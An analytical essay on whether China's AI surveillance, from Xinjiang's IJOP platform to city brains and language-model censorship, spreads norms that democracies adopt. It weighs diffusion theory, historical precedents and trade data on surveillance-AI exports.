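# Do authoritarian uses of AI surveillance set norms that democracies later adopt?

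## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Surveillance AI is software that identifies, tracks or flags people in video, online posts or records. Governments of every kind use it, but China's government has gone unusually far. In the Xinjiang region, authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores to monitor the Uyghur minority. Chinese companies, including Huawei and Hikvision, sell similar equipment abroad, and some of the buyers are democracies. The equipment is often sold as a "safe city" package of cameras, networks, analysis software and a police command centre.

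Many scholars and policy analysts believe that sales of Chinese surveillance equipment also spread a view of what a state may do to the people it governs. Others answer that democracies have their own reasons for watching their populations, and did so long before Chinese firms offered them cameras. The two camps often talk past each other, because "influence" can mean several things and similar policies can have different origins.

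### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that China's practices change what other governments, including democracies, consider acceptable. Just Security's *System Rivalry*, an essay from an American forum on law and security, comes close to this when it says that China exports repressive capacities and is "normalizing their use around the world". It argues that technology usually arrives together with values and ideas about its proper limits. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls Chinese surveillance exports "powerful instruments of norm diffusion" because, once a system is running, officials reorganise their work around it, constant monitoring comes to seem ordinary, and dependence on Chinese hardware and servicing makes the system hard to replace. Khalil, in *Digital Authoritarianism, China and COVID*, adds that the pandemic emboldened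 China to promote its methods as the world's best practice.

The weak form is that China makes the tools cheaper and more familiar, and governments then use them for ends they already had. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a commentary by Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, makes this case. China built its surveillance apparatus over decades, on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police. A government without that network can now buy key components off the shelf. They argue that buyers as different as Myanmar's junta and the elected governments of Indonesia and the Philippines share a wish among elites for more control, which does not require Chinese ideology. At one point they lean towards the strong form, writing that installed systems carry authoritarian assumptions about government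 and may outlast whoever bought them. Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy*, stayed closer to the weak form. He judged China's main motive to be commercial and saw no evidence, at that date, that any other government had matched China's level of AI surveillance.

Carrozza and colleagues also dispute a premise behind much of this debate, that AI simply favours autocracies. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* holds that the current technological transition empowers authoritarian regimes. Carrozza and colleagues reply that autocracies "are not simply collecting a dividend". They point to the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests and whose counts kept rising as digital control deepened, and to the anti-lockdown protests of 2022, which grew across the country despite heavy censorship. They concede that surveillance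 may have prevented other protests, so the counts cannot show that the tools fail. Their argument still bears on imitation, because a government that copies only what works must first see the tools working.

Writers also differ over which countries they think are being influenced. Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Norms* (2020) focuses mostly on fragile democracies and names Hungary, Poland and Kenya. The Lowy analysis focuses on the hybrid regimes of the Asia-Pacific. Neither argument automatically applies to mature democracies, which researchers on the surveillance trade define as countries scoring 7 or more on the Polity scale, an index of how democratic a political system is. Claims about Britain or Germany would need evidence from those countries.

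### What a norm is, and how one spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of norms in international politics. It defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Applied to states, a norm is a shared expectation about what a state may properly do, which is different from how often states do it. For example, a hundred cities could install cameras without the norm changing, if everyone still thought mass tracking was wrong.

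How, then, does anyone observe a norm? Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, since otherwise there would have been nothing to explain. The same reading works for surveillance. A police chief who defends face recognition with promises of narrow use and early deletion is still answering to a norm against watching everybody. If over the years the defences grow shorter and then stop, the norm has probably moved. (Probably, because a programme that nobody has noticed produces no defences either.)

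Norms that succeed pass through three stages. During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", people or groups with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a few governments to adopt the norm, usually by working through an organisation that gives them an audience. If enough states adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many norms never do. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters which states adopt it, since a ban on land mines, for example, needs the countries that make them. After the tipping point comes a cascade, in which governments adopt the norm even without pressure at home, because they want legitimacy, want to belong, or want others to think well of them. For example, twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.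 The third stage is internalisation, when people no longer debate the norm.

Parts of this pattern are easy to find in China's case. Chinese diplomats promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that outsiders should not raise human-rights objections to what a state does within its own digital borders. Just Security credits them with real success at the UN Human Rights Council. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, argues that Chinese disruption of RightsCon, a digital rights conference, undermines efforts to develop shared norms on those rights.

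The phrase "given identity" is a problem for the strong claim. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that states follow liberal norms partly because they take pride in being liberal, and that norms spread best from countries others see as successful and desirable models. A democracy that defines itself against China has a motive to avoid resembling it, so the strong claim should hold more readily for hybrid regimes than for mature democracies. An extreme case like Xinjiang could still influence democracies that have no wish to imitate it, by making a few thousand cameras at home look moderate in comparison. That influence would be very hard to detect.

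### How one government's choice reaches another

Political scientists call the wider process diffusion, in which one state's choice changes the chance that another state will do the same. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, sorted the ways this can happen into learning, emulation, competition and coercion. The list has become standard, although Blatter, Portmann and Rausis (2021), in *Theorizing policy diffusion*, complain that it is patchy.

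Learning means copying a practice because its results elsewhere look good. Officials see what happened in another country and revise their beliefs about what a policy will do. Their revised beliefs may still be wrong, since they may look only at famous successes or at the countries they happen to talk to. Vietnam, which is not a democracy, offers an example in surveillance. *Digital Surveillance Trends and Chinese Influence in Light of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Germanò, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the country kept Chinese firms out of its 5G network and favoured home-grown technology companies, but took technical training from Chinese authorities and companies while it expanded its own surveillance.

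Emulation means copying a practice because of who else uses it, without first judging whether it works. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish it from learning with the example of two children. One avoids a hot burner after watching somebody get hurt, and has learned from an action. The other jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did, and is copying an actor. Vietnam may also be a case of emulation. Germanò and colleagues suggest that China's example can help justify intrusive practices by making them look normal, whether or not they achieve much. One country can therefore fit both descriptions, and the categories blur in real cases.

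Competition means matching a rival's policy to avoid losing investment or exports. Researchers have traced it in tax cuts and investment treaties. In a hypothetical surveillance case, one country loosens its rules on collecting face images to attract companies that train recognition software, and its neighbour does the same to keep its own companies. Competition can also push standards up. Gilardi (2012) notes in *Transnational diffusion* that when California tightened its limits on car emissions, manufacturers that needed the California market complied. A large market with strict privacy rules might likewise lead camera makers to meet its standards.

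Coercion means that a powerful state or institution changes the incentives of a weaker one. Feldstein predicted that governments dependent on Chinese technology would come under greater pressure to align with China's agenda. His prediction was not specifically about pressure to adopt surveillance. The lending practices that Germanò and colleagues describe are evidence against coercion, since Chinese finance comes with few conditions on domestic policy. This is much of its appeal to governments that other lenders turn away. Simmons and colleagues would accept a claim of coercion only with a named coercer, proof that it wanted the policy, and an identifiable means of pressure.

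All of these mechanisms can produce the same pattern, in which a place adopts a policy after its neighbour did. Shipan and Volden distinguished between them for anti-smoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They measured learning by how widely other cities in the state had already adopted a law, and imitation by whether the nearest larger city had. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded soonest, and small cities relied on it more than large ones did. If policing resembles smoking law, which is a guess, small police forces would be the most likely to buy what the nearest larger city has without checking whether it works.

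### Why resemblance proves little

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper comparing the marriage customs of different peoples and objected that some of them might have got their customs from a common source. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that one government influenced another because they have the same policy, when each may have adopted it independently. For that reason Simmons and colleagues start by assuming that each government decided independently, and ask for evidence strong enough to overturn that assumption.

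The most ordinary alternative explanation is a common cause, since states under the same pressure often do the same thing. Wright notes that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to expanded surveillance in the United States and other democracies, and the pandemic put another shared pressure on nearly every government at once. Cheaper cameras are harder to classify. Simmons and colleagues would treat a worldwide fall in prices as a common shock, separate from diffusion. But if orders from the Chinese state helped lower the price, the shock is partly a result of Chinese policy, and the weak claim is about cases like this.

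Another alternative is that democracies may develop these practices on their own. Feldstein recalls the 1970s revelations that the FBI, CIA and NSA had monitored civil rights protesters and political activists. These agencies did so without needing a Chinese model. Influence can also run from democracies to autocracies. Just Security reports that authoritarian-leaning governments have directly copied democracies' flawed rules for online platforms.

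Statistical work on diffusion tries to deal with these alternatives by means of what Gilardi describes as a spatial lag. In simplified form the model is

$$y_{i,t} = \rho \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, y_{j,t-1} + \beta x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *y* is the policy of country *i* in year *t*, and the sum is the average policy of other countries a year earlier. The weights *w* measure how closely each is tied to country *i*, for example through trade or language. The term *x* covers domestic conditions and shared pressures, and *ε* is whatever remains. If *ρ* is clearly above zero, the choices of connected countries seem to matter. However, the estimate is only as good as the weights and the list of shared pressures, and a shock that the researcher left out will look like influence.

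The other method is to trace a single decision through its documents. Gilardi retells a case from research on tax havens, in which Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist so literally that its law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list. Evidence about surveillance is rarely this good.

Diffusion also does not always make countries more alike. If a parliament outlaws a practice because its members have read about its use in China, China's example has still influenced the law.

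### Four tests

Four questions separate influence from its look-alikes.

1. Did the authoritarian use come first? If a democracy already had the practice, it did not get it from China. The date has to belong to a particular practice, such as live facial recognition (comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time), because surveillance in general is too old to date usefully.

2. Is there a channel of contact? Sales, loans, training visits and meetings of standards bodies all qualify. News coverage does as well, but every government has access to that, so it tells us little about why one adopted the practice and another did not.

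3. Do decision-makers cite the authoritarian example, or show that they studied it? Copied wording, records of study tours and procurement files are the best evidence. Ministers in a democracy have good reason not to name China as their model, so their silence counts for less than it would in tax law.

4. Would the practice have come anyway? This is the hardest to answer. It calls for a comparison with similar places that had no such contact, or for plans that predate the contact.

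The weak claim could still be true if officials don't cite authoritarian uses, because a low price can persuade a city treasurer who has never thought about China. A lack of citations would be stronger evidence against the strong claim, that officials changed their minds about what is proper, because such a change should show up in how they justify their decisions.

### Tool, purpose and safeguard

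"Adopting China's model" can mean buying a tool, taking up a purpose such as tracking dissent, or dropping a legal safeguard. A government can do any one of these without the others. Brazil, for example, adopted facial recognition but kept a legal safeguard. Demand for the technology rose there during the pandemic, helped by Chinese suppliers, but Germanò and colleagues found that arguments over its legality under a privacy law inspired by the European Union's limited its use.

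Suppose a port city of half a million people, in a democracy, has had two years of rising car theft. It buys 600 cameras and recognition software from a Chinese vendor that underbid two rivals. So far the city has adopted only the technology, because local law requires police to get a judge's warrant before searching the footage for a face and to delete the footage after 30 days.

The following spring, dockworkers march against layoffs. Some of them block a road, and police use this as grounds for a warrant to identify the organisers. The police are now using the cameras for a new purpose without breaking a rule. This is usually called function creep, the use of a system beyond the purpose that justified it. Suppose instead that the march never happens, and the council, tired of delays in theft cases, abolishes the warrant requirement and keeps footage for a year. The cameras are still used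 for stolen cars, but a safeguard is gone. The next city along the coast could make both changes with cameras from a domestic manufacturer.

The four tests can give a different answer for each change. The camera contract shows there was contact, but the city had two other bids and would probably have bought a system anyway. For the march, one would want to know whether the vendor's trainers taught police to pick out organisers, or whether the force had kept files on the dockers' union since the 1970s. For the warrant rule, one would check the council's minutes to see whether anyone brought up policing in other countries or whether the members talked only about cars.

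## What China built, and which parts came from democracies

China's surveillance consists of many systems that different agencies bought at different times. Some resemble those in London or Rio de Janeiro, and others have no close parallel in a democracy. Whether a democracy is copying China therefore depends on which practice it is adopting and who had it first.

### Cameras, police databases and city brains

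Two programmes account for most of the street cameras. Project Skynet covers the cities, and Project Sharp Eyes, which started around 2016, extends coverage to the countryside. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* (2019) traces some of the early installations to a central government document of 2005. Shenzhen began putting up cameras in large numbers the next year and had 1.34 million by 2017. Market researchers counted 176 million across the country in 2016, in public and private places together. (Their often-quoted figure of 626 million was a forecast for 2020.)

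The police databases are older. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project, which aimed to link the files of police forces across the country and set up command centres where analysts could use them. The national identity number ties these files together. People in China need their identity card for so many services that nearly every record about a person carries that person's number.

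City management systems, or "city brains", came later. *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), describes the one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The Pudong system dates from 2018 and tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to breaches of the rubbish rules. Each township has a smaller platform beneath it. For the town of Zhangjiang, officials ordered software from the technology company Baidu to spot illegally parked cars and unlicensed street vendors, and to raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The order did not specify what sort of crowd. Crowd monitoring and parking enforcement were in the same contract from the start, so this is hardly function creep.

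### One driver's data in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers records on the residents of Xinjiang and sends police the names of people it flags as suspicious. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 copy of the phone app that officers use with the platform, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. The researchers had no password, so they never saw the central system or any real records. They learned the questions and tasks the app gives officers, but not exactly how the central system flags people.

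Suppose a mechanic in Urumqi, the regional capital, borrows her cousin's car for a week. This example uses the app's actual rules.

The platform already holds a detailed file on her. Officials who visited her home entered her height, blood type, religious and political status and the colour of her own car, all under her identity number. Checkpoints record where she goes. At some of them, machines called "data doors" also read her phone's identifying numbers without her knowledge as she walks through. The platform monitors her electricity use and apparently draws on records of the parcels she receives. Separately, the authorities have collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65, and police can link hers to the same identity number.

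Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read number plates and required drivers to swipe their identity cards. If a woman stops for petrol in her cousin's car, the plate identifies her cousin and the card identifies her, and that mismatch is enough for an alert. Much of the platform appears to work through simple rules like this one, which prompts an investigation when the driver is not the owner. She could also have set off an alert if she had used too much electricity, left the area where she is registered, or if her phone had gone offline. The app lists 36 types of person for special attention, including people who seldom use their front door, people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", and people who have given up their smartphones. It also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

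An officer now receives her details and a record of her visits to petrol stations. The officer questions her, chooses a reason from a menu (borrowed, bought or sold, rented, hired, other) and notes whether she seems suspicious and needs further investigation. Other forms in the app cover her bank account, her relatives, her contacts abroad and the contents of her phone. For people flagged at a checkpoint, the code lists three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

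Interviews with former residents give some idea of how officers use these powers, which the code cannot show. A student whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that an official phoned her mother, asked how long she had had her phone number, and accused her of lying when she answered eleven years. Her mother was frightened and used her son's identity card to get a new SIM card. Two days later the authorities detained both mother and son. A man called Alim, who had just been released from detention, set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall. Police advised him to stay away from public places and said that the list changed every day.

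The app also prompts officers to investigate people whose relatives have only opened a new phone account. Officials justify the surveillance as a response to terrorism, but Human Rights Watch concluded that fighting genuine terrorism was not a central goal, because most of the behaviour on the lists has no clear connection with it.

### How far the records join up

Xinjiang's surveillance system links data on fuel, electricity, phones, checkpoints and home visits to each person's identity number. It depends on a huge amount of manual work. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, and one official wrote that colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the work the platform required. Early versions mistakenly marked some people as high risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, police had orders to follow the results anyway.

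The platform may also be limited to Xinjiang. When it loses track of someone, officers choose an explanation from a menu, and one option is that the person "has left Xinjiang". Human Rights Watch points out that a platform linked to police systems in the rest of China would presumably already have that information.

Elsewhere, the systems are less closely connected. Ryan and colleagues found in state media and procurement papers that Chinese officials themselves consider the linking of data across departments and localities unfinished. A Shanghai news outlet reported in 2019 that Pudong's city brain shared some 8,000 video channels with the police, while Western reports in 2021 put the number of connected cameras at 290,000 or more. The years differ, and a channel may not be the same as a camera, but the gap gives reason to doubt that the police can see everything district officials can see.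 Shanghai, Anhui and Jiangsu each have their own software for handling criminal cases.

Surveillance systems that are only partly integrated can still find a particular person. After the 2022 protests against pandemic lockdowns, police went to the homes of people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers on the day. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security's newspaper reported that a camera match in Hangzhou led to a fugitive's arrest within 17 minutes, though the ministry had good reason to choose its best example.

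Social credit is probably the least unified of China's systems, though it is the one foreigners most often imagine as fully unified. The government published a national plan for it in 2014, but what exists is a collection of blacklists, company records and local schemes under different agencies. The best-known blacklist, kept by the Supreme People's Court, bars people who defy court judgments, usually over debts, from buying plane tickets or seats on high-speed trains. Much of the rest of the system concerns businesses. Some cities tried points schemes for residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, everyone started with 1,000 points, and local officials recorded good and bad deeds by hand. Sesame Credit, which foreign reports often mistook for the state's system, was a voluntary score from a payments company. Since the end of 2020, the central government has told local authorities not to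 punish people through social credit without a legal basis. The European Union has banned social scoring, often with China in mind, although China has no nationwide citizen score.

### Language models in censorship and the courts

The newest practices use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Chinese law makes online platforms responsible for what their users post, so every platform needs censors. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance now sell censorship as a service to smaller companies. Baidu's version screens text, images, sound and live video, blocks what it scores as a violation, and passes borderline cases to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded language and shifts in what is politically sensitive. Commercial models are also weak in Uyghur and Tibetan,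 so the state is paying for models in minority languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring what people say in those languages.

Developers have to censor the models as well. A national standard issued in 2025 requires them to discard any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal or undesirable", and to test the finished model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk.

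Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek, a language model developed in China, to their systems for dispatching officers, analysing data and predicting risks. These announcements are weak evidence that the bureaus actually use it, and Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI in the city brains is still at an early stage.

The courts and prosecutors have gone further. Shanghai's "206 System", which the company iFlyTek built and the city launched in 2019, combines data from police, prosecutors and courts and advises on whether to arrest a suspect and how dangerous the suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that decisions drew on more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Defendants learn the recommendation but not the data or the model behind it. In 2023 Shanghai prosecutors also began training language models on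 more than 200,000 legal documents, and their case-handling system now recommends sentences. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the model proposes prison has to explain why and fill in an approval form. That form may matter more than the quality of the model, because it makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. The courts already rarely acquitted anyone, and in 2024 they acquitted 418 people, for a conviction rate of 99.7 per cent.

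### How police contracts feed the industry

Police orders help explain why Chinese companies have so much to sell. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of records. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched nearly three million government contracts and picked out 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They then used official registers to find what new software 7,837 such companies had produced.

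The economists first asked whether unrest leads police to buy facial-recognition software. They compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide trends. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was followed in the next quarter by a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in facial-recognition contracts, with a standard error of about 0.04. Something else, such as a local boom, could have caused both the unrest and the contracts. To address this, the economists used only the part of local unrest that they could predict from local weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They chose weather because a thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but gives the police no reason to buy software. This method produced a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. That result is less solid than it looks because the method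 involves random draws, and over a hundred repetitions the median estimate was 0.24, which is still positive.

Their next question was whether the purchases work. In simplified form the model is

$$\text{Unrest}_{i,t} = \beta_1 A_{i,t-1} + \beta_2 W_{i,t} + \beta_3\,(W_{i,t} \times A_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *A* is the stock of facial-recognition contracts the police in prefecture *i* had built up by the previous quarter, and *W* measures how far the weather favours unrest. If the technology suppresses protest, *β₃* should be negative, because the same weather would produce less unrest where police have more AI. The estimates were 0.92 for *β₂* and −0.23 for *β₃*, so an extra standard deviation of police AI removed about a quarter of the weather's effect. Police AI and high-resolution cameras together removed more than half. Cameras on their own had no such effect,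 and neither did AI contracts with non-police buyers such as hospitals and schools.

This is the best evidence that such tools work, which Carrozza and colleagues doubt, and another government could learn from it, but it is not overwhelming. In the basic version, *β₃* is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level (5 per cent once the model allows for population), and prefectures that buy a lot of AI may differ from others in ways the controls miss. The economists do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

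Beraja and colleagues then followed the companies. A firm that won its first police contract just after a period of high unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Around five of the ten were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. They had an advantage of about ten products over firms that won their first contract from another public body in a similarly restless place. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced that advantage to four products, with a standard error almost as large. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjusts for too much, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps.

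Police contracts can also help companies by giving them data. Facial recognition software improves when it is trained on more faces, and the police have images of more faces than anyone else. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) ranked contracts by how much surveillance video the police agency could collect. Firms with data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with data-poor ones. *AI-tocracy* found that firms with police contracts also wrote more software for storing and managing large data sets, which is indirect evidence that they receive the data.

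These results support the weak claim about cheaper and more familiar tools. Neither paper measured prices, but both suggest that surveillance within China gives Chinese companies more products to offer abroad.

### Who came first

For most of the components, a democracy has an earlier date.

| Practice | Earlier use in a democracy | Use in China |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded street cameras | British towns, mid-1990s | Shenzhen, from 2006 |
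| Scanning crowds for wanted faces | Newham in London, 1998; Tampa, Florida, 2001 | Many cities, 2010s |
| "Intelligence-led policing" | British police, 1990s | Ministry of Public Security, 2003 |
| City command centre fed by many agencies | Rio de Janeiro, 2010 | Pudong, 2018 |
| Risk ratings for named individuals | US courts, 2000s; Chicago police, 2013 | Xinjiang, from about 2016; Shanghai, 2019 |
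| Identity checks before posting online | South Korea, 2007 | Beijing microblogs, 2011; national rule, 2012 |

These dates show that democracies did not need China's example to begin, but not that China copied them. The exception is intelligence-led policing, which Human Rights Watch describes as a British model that the Chinese ministry adopted. China may have come first with sentencing software. A court in Shandong province adopted it in 2006, and the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak did so in 2020. But courts have their own reasons to automate. Brazil's courts have developed or introduced more than 140 AI programs, and the usual explanation is their enormous backlog.

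It is harder to say whether police data platforms came from China or from democracies. The Golden Shield predates New York's Domain Awareness System, which has linked cameras, number-plate readers and police records since 2012. But the closest forerunner of the Xinjiang platform was Total Information Awareness, a programme started in 2002 by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It planned to search financial, travel, medical and communications records for patterns that might come before a terrorist attack. The big-data project that CETC presented in March 2016 had nearly the same aim. CETC promised to collate information about people's everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity in order to predict terrorism. The American programme caused an outcry, and Congress cut off its funding in 2003, though some of its parts survived inside the intelligence agencies. Large-scale linking of federal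 records became a political issue in the United States again in 2025.

Ten years after that vote, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents on secret surveillance programmes. The NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk and obtaining foreigners' messages from American internet companies. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, was tapping undersea cables. So two mature democracies were collecting data on a vast scale before the Xinjiang platform existed. These programmes are odd precedents for a norm because they were secret, but once they were public, the American government had to defend them. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the phone programme went beyond the law, and Congress ended bulk collection of those records. Collection from internet companies continued. The disclosures also gave Chinese officials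 a ready answer to American criticism.

South Korea's case is clearer because everything happened in public. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, to curb online abuse. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in 2012. It found no clear fall in illegal posts, and it objected to the burden on free speech and the risk that stored identity data would leak. China made real-name registration a national requirement for the whole internet that December, after South Korea had tried the practice and its court had rejected it.

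American companies also supplied some of the equipment. Reporters for the Associated Press (2025) concluded that over 25 years these firms "to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state". The firms sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings from Congress. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *US Tech Companies Enabled the Surveillance and Detention of Hundreds of Thousands*, government blueprints show that IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on predictive policing for the Golden Shield in 2009. Leaked emails show that during the 2010s IBM's agents in China sold the Xinjiang police and the Ministry of State Security the company's i2 software, which police analysts use to map links between people.

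In Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation*, IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions". It said it knew of no current abuse of older systems and that any misuse was outside its control. Huadi did not respond. Most of the American companies that answered said they had complied with sanctions and export controls. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which had supplied DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police, announced in 2019 that it would stop selling and servicing them in the region.

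The leaked documents are strong evidence that American firms sold surveillance technology to Chinese police. The claim that these firms "designed and built" China's surveillance systems goes further, and it fits the early police networks better than what came later. A Chinese contractor's subsidiary developed the Xinjiang app, using maps from Baidu and face matching from Face++, another Chinese firm. American firms supplied tools and some designs to Chinese police, but that is different from the United States setting a precedent for using them as Xinjiang did, and members of Congress were objecting at the time.

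### What had no precedent

Few of the tools used in Xinjiang were new, but the authorities combined them in a new way. Human Rights Watch found no other region, even within China, that had compelled an entire population to give biometric samples on such a scale. The agencies behind the American programmes mostly searched existing records, while Xinjiang's officials went into people's homes to create new ones and treated lawful habits, such as avoiding the front door, as grounds for investigation. The consequences also differed, since a flag in Xinjiang could lead to months in a camp without a lawyer or a trial.

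Two of the newer practices also have no obvious democratic precedent. China requires developers to test language models for political content before release, and Shanghai's prosecutors have to justify being more lenient than the software recommends. American courts had used risk scores for years, but as advice that a judge could set aside.

The other difference is who can stop a programme. Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, and a court struck down South Korea's real-name rule. China's Ministry of Public Security answers only to the Communist Party, and no Chinese court or legislature has shut down anything comparable. If China's example is changing norms in democracies, the clearest signs would be compulsory biometrics for whole populations, detention of people because a computer flagged them, or the removal of the institutions that can stop a programme.

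## Trade in surveillance AI: which countries buy from China

Winning a police contract at home makes a Chinese company more likely to export. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compiled a list of international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021 to identify the foreign customers. The latest version is from April 2025, and according to Kao's website, the *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit it.

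The paper offers the most detailed evidence so far on whether equipment sales spread Chinese surveillance practices to other countries. For mature democracies, the evidence mostly suggests that they do not, since these countries buy a lot of surveillance AI but seldom from Chinese companies.

### How the economists found the deals

Customs statistics have no category for AI, so they don't record this trade separately. Beraja and colleagues began with the bibliography of Feldstein's 2019 report on AI surveillance for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It had 1,300 entries on 75 importing countries. A program downloaded each source and extracted the companies, the countries, the year, and whether the sale was for a "smart city" system. A research assistant then checked whether each source described a real international sale, and only 313 of the 1,300 did.

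Feldstein's report was only a snapshot because one researcher and some volunteers had done all the work. The economists therefore searched news coverage and the website of every company in the report, and found 15,351 more sources. They applied the same procedure to these, with a person checking every entry, which brought the total to 1,377 deals. To test how much the program missed, they read all 206 documents about Google that it had rejected and found two genuine deals.

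Because a report about surveillance states might also have focused on the most worrying companies, the economists repeated the search for 2,878 companies that the financial database Capital IQ lists in this industry. The final list has 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China leads with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For smart city systems alone, China has 158 and Germany is second with 124. Most of the analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals, 238 of them Chinese and 211 American.

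The term "surveillance AI" covers a broad range of deals here. The list includes a Huawei safe city in Laos, security equipment that the German company Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police pursue drug smugglers. The economists also include sales to private companies because many of these buyers are subcontractors for a government, but a deal's presence on the list is weaker evidence of state surveillance than a police contract would be.

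### China's lead as an exporter

China exports a great deal of everything, so 250 deals might reflect nothing more than the size of its economy. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For those they used sixteen customs categories from United Nations trade statistics. In simplified form the model is

$$T_{ijs} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_i + \beta_2 A_s + \beta_3\,(C_i \times A_s) + \text{controls}_{ij} + u_{ijs}$$

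Here *T* is 1 if country *i* sold technology *s* to country *j*, and 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 when the seller is China, and *A* is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. The controls are the GDP of both countries and the distance between them, and *u* is the error term. *β₁* measures how much more likely China is than other exporters to sell technologies other than surveillance AI, and *β₃* measures how much larger that difference is for surveillance AI.

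The estimate of *β₁* was −0.026, with a standard error of 0.024. Allowing for GDP and distance, China is an ordinary exporter of other advanced technology. The estimate of *β₃* was 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. To see what that means, imagine that China and a comparable exporter each sell lasers to 70 countries out of 100. If the other exporter sells surveillance AI to 10 of the 100, China would sell it to about 57. (It does not follow that China sells AI to more countries than it sells lasers.)

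China's lead over other exporters in general shrinks to 0.383 when the economists count only smart city deals and to 0.444 when they use only the deals in Feldstein's bibliography, with standard errors of about 0.03 in both cases. The United States has the next largest advantage. In a direct comparison, China leads it by 0.172, with a standard error of 0.043.

These figures compare customs records, which include even small shipments of goods such as lasers, with AI deals, which are counted only if someone announced them. If Chinese companies publicise their sales more than Japanese or French ones do, the model will count some of that extra publicity as extra trade. The comparison group is also a little odd, since one of its "frontier" categories is steam turbines. I doubt better data would erase China's lead, but the 47-point figure is only a rough estimate.

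### Who buys from China

Beraja and colleagues count buyers with a Polity score of at least 7 as "mature democracies." Forty-eight of the 100 largest economies meet that threshold, so the category includes many more countries than Britain, Germany and their peers. They group the other 52 together as weak democracies and autocracies.

| Average number of deals per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
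|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Smart city deals, from all exporters | 14.7 | 6.4 |
| Smart city deals, from China | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Mature democracies make more than twice as many deals on average as the other group, as one would expect of richer countries. Chinese companies supply about 9 per cent of those deals, against 26 per cent in the other group. China and the United States together supply only four of the average mature democracy's 18 deals, and the other 31 exporting countries supply the rest. The number of deals varies widely among mature democracies, with a standard deviation of 32.3, so a few heavy buyers pull the average up.

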